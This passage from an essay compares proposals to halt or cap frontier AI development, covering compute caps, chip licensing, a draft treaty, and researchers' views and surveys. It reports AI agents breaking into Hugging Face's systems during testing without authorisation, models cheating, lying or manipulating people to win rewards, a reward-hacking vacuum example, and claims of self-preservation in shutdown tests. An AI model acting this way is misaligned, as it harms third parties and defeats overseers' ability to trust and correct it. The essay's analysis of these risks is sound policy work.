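Dividing the first by the second shows how long a cluster at the speed limit would take to reach the training cap:

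10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Someone trying to exceed the training cap in secret would have to run a cluster of that size for nearly four months. Ten times as many chips would take under 12 days but would be much easier to find.

The training cap is high by 2025 standards. It is about 250 times the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and 200 times their estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that nobody had yet trained a system with as much compute as the cap allows. But the compute behind notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, according to *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*. If the largest run in March 2025 used a tenth of the cap, runs growing at that rate would have reached the cap around November 2026.

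A company might try to evade the cap by training a huge model, using it to generate training data for a small one, and reporting only the small one's compute. Aguirre would count the compute used for both, but not the compute used for models that people trained and then discarded, so a company could train twenty models just under the cap and keep the best.

To enforce the caps, he would license computation chip by chip. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would permit a certain amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received new permission. Several governors could share this power, for example by requiring signatures from three out of five. Each chip could also be set to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. Phones use similar hardware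 to lock when their owners report them stolen.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident, because current chips probably have security flaws that their owners could exploit. They expect protection against a determined state to take another two to five years to develop, and they want inspectors on site until then.

### Liability and tiers of regulation

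Aguirre doesn't expect the caps alone to stop AGI. Compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so a cap high enough to permit today's models might also permit a dangerous one. He intends the caps mainly to prevent superintelligence and proposes two other measures for AGI.

The quicker option is strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Their developers would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless, as people who keep wild animals or transport explosives often must. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow. Judges could also order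 a company to stop dangerous work.

Aguirre hopes that companies would respond by not building AGI until they could control it. This might deter a cautious board, but a fine cannot compensate anyone for extinction, and a founder who expects to succeed will discount it. He accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent very large harms, and wants regulation to take over as governments develop it:

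| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
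| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

Tier 3 leaves a legal way to build AGI, though nobody can yet give the guarantee it requires for deployment. The table requires only an approved plan before training, which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's warning that building systems first and judging their safety afterwards is "a dangerous road". Elsewhere in the chapter he asks for guarantees before development, which is the safer requirement.

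### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Governors and inspectors need to know where the chips are. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a station sends a chip a message and receives its signed reply within 2 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Internet signals travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, according to Scott Best of the chip company Rambus in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, so the chip is probably within 200 kilometres. Several stations can narrow down its position.

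An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer. If smugglers take a chip registered in Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a station in Singapore will take at least 17 milliseconds, however good the connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, finds checks of this kind the most promising way to verify location.

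The signature is the weak point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let another device near the station answer in its place. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and did so with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The result is encouraging, but a real system would have to tell millions of chips apart and resist attempts to imitate them.

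Smuggling is already a problem. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a cluster at Aguirre's speed limit.

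The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised places. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, answers Nvidia's objection to "kill switches" by claiming that the bill forbids them. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. The bill would help to find chips but would not provide the remote shutdown that Aguirre's licensing needs. A location check also cannot reveal what a chip is computing.

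### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the full text of a possible international agreement. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run it from day to day. They set three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
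- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the first limit in mid-2025. People could keep using them, but companies could not train successors of the same size.

Within 120 days, every country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At realistic efficiency, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass that limit in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to monitor such sites continuously. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also connect the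 chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished model, because with current methods training requires chips to exchange much more data.

The draft also restricts research. Scientists could still work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, but not on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, or better AI chips. For the most dangerous work, the ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher discovered it. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they worked, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

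The draft begins with sanctions and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, it allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A country taking such action would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the action to take territory or change a government.

The treaty would have no end date, and its drafters expect it might last decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they do not know how hard alignment is and do not want the treaty to expire before they find out. Governments would also need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. It is easier to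 end a long treaty early if it proves unnecessary than to extend a short one, because companies would be ready to resume on the day the short one expired.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP for new models |
| Clusters that need special monitoring | About 1,000 H100s or more | More than 16 H100s |
| AI research | No general limits | Bans or monitoring for research that advances general AI or helps evade the treaty |
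| Response to violators | Courts, export controls and chips that stop working | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force if necessary |
| Duration | Until countries agree to raise the caps | Unlimited, possibly decades |

Aguirre's plan would leave most of the AI industry alone, and the United States could begin it by executive order. The MIRI draft would stop nearly all development of general AI. Its training limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, largely because of doubt that a higher limit would remain effective.

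### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, research would cancel the difference between the two limits in a little over six years, when a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today. At the tenfold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues also considered, this would take three years.

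The limit on unmonitored chips would become ineffective even sooner. If progress is threefold a year, five or six chips can do after one year what 16 do now, and after three years a single chip is enough. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

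Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improved, but he admits that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure. Lowering the cap would also be harder than setting it. The cap counts all the compute behind a model's outputs, so a cut to 10²⁶ FLOP would outlaw any model already on sale that exceeded that limit.

The MIRI draft addresses the cause by restricting research, so it is the more consistent plan. But developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, whom governments could plausibly track, and estimate that millions of other people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They accept that small secret projects would be hard to detect.

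Another of the draft's assumptions now looks weaker. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much towards creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, AI was already doing part of Anthropic's research with little supervision. The treaty would let those models keep running, and someone might use them to look for better algorithms. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what users ask models to do as well as whether chips are training new ones, which would be much more intrusive. They warned that delay would have this effect, so the change strengthens their case for acting early, though it also makes their draft less adequate.

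### A sudden jump when the halt ends

Opponents of a pause also fear that progress would accumulate during it and then take effect all at once. Suppose a five-year halt on large training runs ended overnight. Aguirre cites a finding that hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, so the same budget would buy about six times as much computing power. If researchers had kept tripling the efficiency of algorithms each year, training would also be 243 times as efficient. Together, these gains would let a company increase its effective compute about 1,450-fold at once. Without the halt, the same increase would have happened gradually, giving the company more chances to notice that something was wrong.

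The size of the jump depends on what the halt allows. The MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms and better chips, and lets the Executive Council limit chip production. As a result, much less unused progress would build up. Under Aguirre's plan, research would continue, but companies would also use the new algorithms in models below the cap, so people would see much of the progress as it happened.

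Governments could also lift a limit in stages. Tripling it every six months would spread a thousandfold increase over about three years. This works if the halt ends as planned, but not if the treaty collapses. The MIRI draft requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country that leaves to race has little reason to comply, and MIRI itself mentions North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The jump is therefore a good argument against a halt that governments are unlikely to sustain, but a weaker one against halts in general.

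### Safety research without new models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, partly because alignment research would stall. She expected that, without new systems to test ideas on, "plausible-sounding-but-false speculations" would become orthodoxy. Her examples of misleading ideas included the comparison with evolution and the distinction between inner and outer alignment, both of which MIRI still relies on.

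She is right that theories about AI easily go wrong when nobody can check them. But neither plan would take existing models away from researchers, and the MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause would largely not apply to a halt now, because researchers would have far better models to study than they had then. Some safety research also does not need the largest systems, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed with small models.

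Researchers still could not study failures that appear only in more capable models. This is a particular problem for the MIRI draft. One of its possible conditions for ending the halt is a consensus on how to align superintelligence, which researchers would have to reach without testing their methods on anything close to it. The draft suggests that a single, globally monitored project might eventually continue development, which would allow such tests but bring back some of the danger.

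They also reject a short pause in which AI does the alignment research, because early AGI might not be able to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy enough to try. Anthropic's results ease the worry about ability, but only for failures that people can already measure.

### Who would hold the power

Belrose also feared that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". A body that can switch off most of the world's AI chips could use that power against political opponents, and a government that keeps lists of AI researchers may use those lists for other purposes.

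Aguirre tries to limit this danger by having governors measure only how much computation a chip performs, with no access to models or data, and by keeping their software open to inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that people could abuse parts of their plan, but reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

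Their draft also gives the United States and China a great deal of power over everyone else. The two could amend the treaty without a vote by any other member, unless they admitted more countries to the Executive Council. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and the inspectors already at declared sites to monitor the other. The council also reviews military strikes, and a council member that launched one could veto any finding against itself. The drafters kept the council small so that it could act quickly, but they could preserve that speed and still require outside judges to review the use of force.

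Force is the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Treaty members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, though that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty. Aguirre's plan relies less on force, because a country that depends on imported chips can be cut off from them. That will not stop a country that makes its own, so both plans require the United States and China to want the limits themselves.

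## Where the scientists part ways

People who sign the same call for restraint can have different reasons for doing so, and would want different evidence before supporting an end to the restraint. The table compares the best-known advocates of restraint with LeCun and Ng, who oppose any halt.

| Who | What should stop | What would permit going on | Premise that carries the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
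| Tegmark | The race to superintelligence | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | The more intelligent side ends up in control |
| Aguirre | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and anything above his compute caps | For AGI, a guaranteed limit on risk; for superintelligence, an agreement to raise the caps | People are too slow to direct a superintelligence, even a loyal one |
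| Russell | Powerful systems whose developers have not shown that they are safe | Evidence that the risk is below a set limit | Nobody knows how to keep power over something more powerful than people |
| Hinton | Development of superintelligence, with a general slowdown now | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones |
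| Bengio | The development of ever more capable AI, especially agents | A design that cannot harm people, such as a predictor without goals | The danger comes from agency |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All large training runs worldwide | A solution to alignment | Developers cannot choose a system's goals, and would get only one try |
| Amodei | Nothing outright, except full recursive self-improvement | Safeguards that outside evaluators have confirmed | Developers can make AI safe if they have somewhat more time |
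| LeCun | No research | Not applicable | Engineers can give machines safe objectives, and language models will not reach human level |
| Ng | Harmful products, but no research | Compliance with rules for products | Harm comes from applications, not from the underlying technology |

If a company's superhuman system did exactly what its operators wanted in every test, Amodei would probably let the company continue, provided outside evaluators confirmed the results. Russell would ask whether the tests showed that the risk was below a fixed limit. Yudkowsky and Soares would give the tests almost no weight, since a system with bad goals would pass them too. Bengio would want to know whether the system had goals of its own. Aguirre could accept that the system was loyal and still object that nobody could keep up with it, and Tegmark would add that the public had never agreed to it.

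A breakthrough in alignment would therefore probably divide the people who now sign statements together. They can agree for now because nobody has an aligned AGI.

Russell and Amodei disagree about speed. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compares pacing AI development to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. The slower driver has more time before he reaches the cliff, but that helps only if he uses it to fix the brakes. Russell wants a barrier across the road that opens when a developer demonstrates the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines. He thinks Amodei is really asking for the same thing, but that is a generous reading, because Amodei's essay rules out halting.

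The comparison with aeroplanes is also imperfect because AI systems can harm outsiders during testing. An aeroplane that fails on a test flight kills its crew, so regulators can safely put the barrier between testing and sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a barrier at release would not have stopped them. Russell's proposal would have to cover training and testing as well.

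LeCun and Ng view the technology differently. LeCun thinks language models don't understand the physical world well enough and that human-level AI will need another design. The results of 2026 make his view harder to defend, although the most impressive ones came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argues that governments should regulate the blender and the bomb. This approach works if AI can hurt people only after someone builds it into a product, but it works less well for agents that do damage while their developer is still testing them.

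### Changes of mind

Hinton had worked on neural networks for about half a century before they alarmed him. He left Google in May 2023 and told the Guardian that he had realised only "very recently" that large models were "much better than the brain", as Fortune (2023) reported. He thought so mainly because identical copies of a model can each train on different material and then share the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what each one has learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which is far slower.

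At that time he thought a pause was unrealistic, and he did not sign the 2023 letter. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The two decisions are consistent because the Statement would not restrict most AI research.

Hinton took his warning to Congress in September 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) announced that he would speak to senators on 16 September, with Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that when asked at a closed-door briefing how long legislators had, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl" and told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down".

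AI now does some of the work of building its successors, but Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Hinton's one-year deadline is therefore a judgement about where the trend is going. It may still be a sensible deadline for Congress, because passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it could easily take more than a year.

In August 2025 Hinton also proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, saying that a baby and its mother are the one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Aguirre would not accept this, because he wants people to keep making decisions and a baby makes very few. Developers would also have to solve alignment first, since evolution gave mothers these instincts and nobody knows how to train them into a machine.

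Bengio changed his mind the same year, signing the pause letter in March 2023 and turning his research to safety. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take a few decades to a century, but now thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades. Unlike Hinton, he has built a research programme around an alternative.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark took a more mixed view, describing a dozen possible futures with advanced AI, from utopias to human extinction, and inviting readers to choose among them. In one, which he named "1984", a surveillance state permanently bans research that could lead to superintelligence. He was therefore well aware of the enforcement danger that Belrose fears before he began to campaign for a halt.

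Shashi Tharoor, an Indian politician, writes in The New Indian Express that the book's message was "mindful optimism", and that Tegmark now admits he and his colleagues were far too conservative about how soon human-level AI would arrive. When a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024, Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

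Tegmark's reasoning has changed less than his conclusion. In *Life 3.0*, he defined life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and looked forward to such life spreading through the universe. In an October 2026 interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, he used nearly the same definition to argue that superintelligence would be a new species, since robots could build the factories that make more robots. He then asked why people should agree to give up control of the Earth. The definition does little to support his alarm, because a computer virus also copies itself, but the question about consent is a stronger argument.

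Tegmark told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* in autumn 2026 that AI was already out of control. He is right if he means that no company feels able to leave the race. But OpenAI stopped training runs and withdrew a model that year, so people could still switch the systems off.

Russell told ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* in November 2026 that the first edition of his AI textbook, from 1994, overlooked a flaw in what he now calls the "standard model", in which an agent maximises some fixed measure of performance. The flaw is that no single measure can include everything that matters to people. In an example from the book, a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for collecting dirt can get the highest score by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the same dirt again. Russell now wants machines that are never certain what people want, as in the off-switch game.

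He is not sure this will work, as The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported in October 2026. If alignment turns out to be impossible, Russell's barrier would never open for superintelligence, and his position would be much closer to a permanent ban than he usually makes it sound.

In November, in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he distinguished a slow loss of control from a fast one. In the slow version, AI replaces people, and the problem gets worse because their abilities weaken as they hand over the work. In the fast version, powerful machines see people as a threat and destroy them. Russell said there that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct". The shutdown experiments don't support a claim that strong, because a clear instruction removed the behaviour in Google DeepMind's tests.

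Paul Christiano's change may be the most informative, because he helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures published that November in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He compared the Hugging Face attack with an attempted takeover and found nearly the same sequence of steps. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

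Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the security and rules they would need to slow down more later. This answers Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with the extra time.

Executives have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Yudkowsky changed his mind much earlier. In 2000, he set up the institute that later became MIRI, aiming to hasten superintelligence, but he came to fear it within a few years.

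These changes of mind are some evidence that the danger is real, because most of these people had built careers on AI and several had to admit they had been wrong. But they reacted to the same few models and often talk to one another, so their shifts are not independent evidence. LeCun and Ng looked at the same models and did not change their minds.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject the idea that AGI will arrive suddenly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society about as fast as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, making useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work.

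Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. The two expect hospitals, courts and banks to be at least as slow with AI, because mistakes there are serious and regulators require evidence. Models that pass a bar exam still cannot do most of a lawyer's daily work.

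They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable at less important work before anyone gives it power over something important, so a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail long before it could do much harm. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example with better computer security, and they oppose keeping AI in a few hands because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

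This is a good argument against forecasts that most jobs will vanish within a few years. It also weakens the argument about human replacement, since slow change gives voters time to pass laws about ownership and liability. But AI research is unusually easy for AI to enter. The companies that build the tools are also their first users, and they don't need a regulator's permission to use a new model on their own code. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the approved code.

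The reply about loss of control assumes that a system has only the power people give it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without anyone giving them access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have kept the agents out, and that this is the kind of resilience they recommend. Whether it would be enough depends on whether defenders can improve as fast as the models do.

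Slow adoption also reduces the harm a pause would do. If firms and hospitals need decades to make full use of existing models, they would lose little in the next few years from a halt in training larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw this conclusion, because they think the danger is too small to justify the restriction.

### If an AGI would be a person

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, accepts the premise of the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors. In 1985 he argued that a universal computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so he is confident that people can build AGI. But his conclusion about what people should do with AGI once they have built it is almost the opposite of the article's.

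Deutsch developed his view in the essays *Creative Blocks* (2012) and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He argues roughly as follows:

1. What makes people special is that they create new explanations, and there is no explanation that they are in principle unable to understand.
2. A true AGI would have the same ability, so it would be a person.
3. A mind that can create explanations can also question its goals, so nobody can fix them in advance.
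4. Trying to do so would be slavery, and slaves have good reason to revolt.

He recommends treating an AGI as parents should treat a child, by giving it an education and rights. He also thinks that AGI could surpass people only in speed and memory, which people could add to themselves with better computers. If so, Aguirre's comparison to a fern running General Motors is wrong, because people could catch up with an AGI, whereas a fern could not learn to run a company.

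The argument depends on a strict idea of AGI that present systems may not meet. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would accept a future model as an AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how and why it had done so. Deutsch agreed. Claude's part in the Riemann proof falls short of that standard, because a proof that nobody yet fully understands is hardly an explanation.

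A system can be dangerous without passing Deutsch's test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, may have understood nothing in his sense. Speed also matters more than he allows. Aguirre's slow executive would lose track of her staff even if, given enough time, she could understand each of their decisions.

If Deutsch is right that AGI would be a person, that is a strong reason not to build it yet, because companies are racing to create workers that they can copy by the million, sell by the hour and delete. People who planned to treat their children this way should not have any. A pause would restrain only the people who want to build an AGI, not the AGI itself, and it would give them time to decide what they would owe such a person. Deutsch's objection does count against Russell's proposed machine, which would exist to serve human preferences, and against any plan to build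 AGI first and control it afterwards.

### Dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen, who trained as a physicist and co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, accepts that superintelligence might lead to catastrophe, but he disagrees with the usual argument about where the danger comes from. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power that comes from deep knowledge of the world, whoever uses it. Nuclear physics gave people both reactors and bombs. A superintelligence would discover much more, and some of its discoveries might be what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause enormous harm.

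The danger of a recipe depends heavily on how many people can follow it. Suppose that one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would kill everyone if they could. If anybody could follow the recipe, and it gave each of those 80 a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55%. If only 10,000 specialists could follow it, probably none of them would want to kill everyone.

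Alignment does not remove this danger, because a system that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants a weapon. Nielsen worries that alignment may even make things worse. Companies need obedient systems that they can sell, so alignment research also helps them build more powerful systems sooner.

Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, and use it to find vaccines and repair insecure software. These defenses might work while a few careful companies hold the best models, but Russell doubts they will work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. He told ERR Novaator that within a year these models might be so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people, who could remove the safeguards and design biological weapons. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he wants manufacturers to build a safety lock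 into the chips.

Nielsen's argument also counts against the alternatives to AGI. A narrow tool for designing viruses could supply a recipe for ruin, and so could an honest answer from Bengio's Scientist AI. The safeguards that Aguirre and Bengio propose depend on controlling who has the system. If Nielsen is right, a government that banned AGI and encouraged powerful tools would address only part of the danger.

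### What surveys of AI researchers find

The largest surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to the latest survey, in 2023, and 2,778 replied, or about 15%. Half of those who answered the relevant question put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more.

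In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed than the current one, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. Many who saw some risk of extinction evidently did not want progress to slow down.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. This is a fair complaint about the extinction question, since people who have to name a probability for a strange event seldom write zero. It applies less to the speed question, which also offered faster progress as an answer.

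The low response rate is a further problem. The share of all invited researchers who favour slower progress could be anywhere from 5%, if everyone who did not reply wanted faster progress, to 90%, if they all wanted slower progress. The truth is surely nowhere near either extreme, and AI Impacts kept hints about the topic out of its invitations so that worried researchers would not be more likely to reply. But a three-point difference between "slower" and "faster" still means very little.

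Two other surveys dealt with speed more directly. In one, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said that nobody should develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% wanted to push ahead. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, two thirds of them academics according to The Decoder, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control AGI, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. People who think AGI is far away have little reason to want a halt, so their answers might be different after the events of 2026.

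Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers choose extinction as their greatest worry. It also reports that a larger group worries about the control or alignment of future systems, though most see present ones as a normal technology. MIT Sloan reports that 272 experts, who assessed a list of AI risks instead of choosing their greatest worry, put the catastrophic ones far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate.

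The most recent survey is also the weakest. The website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, 15.7% wanted to suspend it for a time, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Together, 54.9% favoured a slowdown or a pause, but even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below half. The respondents also came from many specialities, and anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI could qualify.

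The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so comparing that 54.9% with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 cannot establish that researchers' views have changed. The public statements of 2026 do make some shift likely.

More Cybernews respondents named deliberate misuse by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years (37.9%) than named misaligned systems (20.4%), the danger Yudkowsky fears. Another 28.2% named effects on society, such as concentrated power. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.
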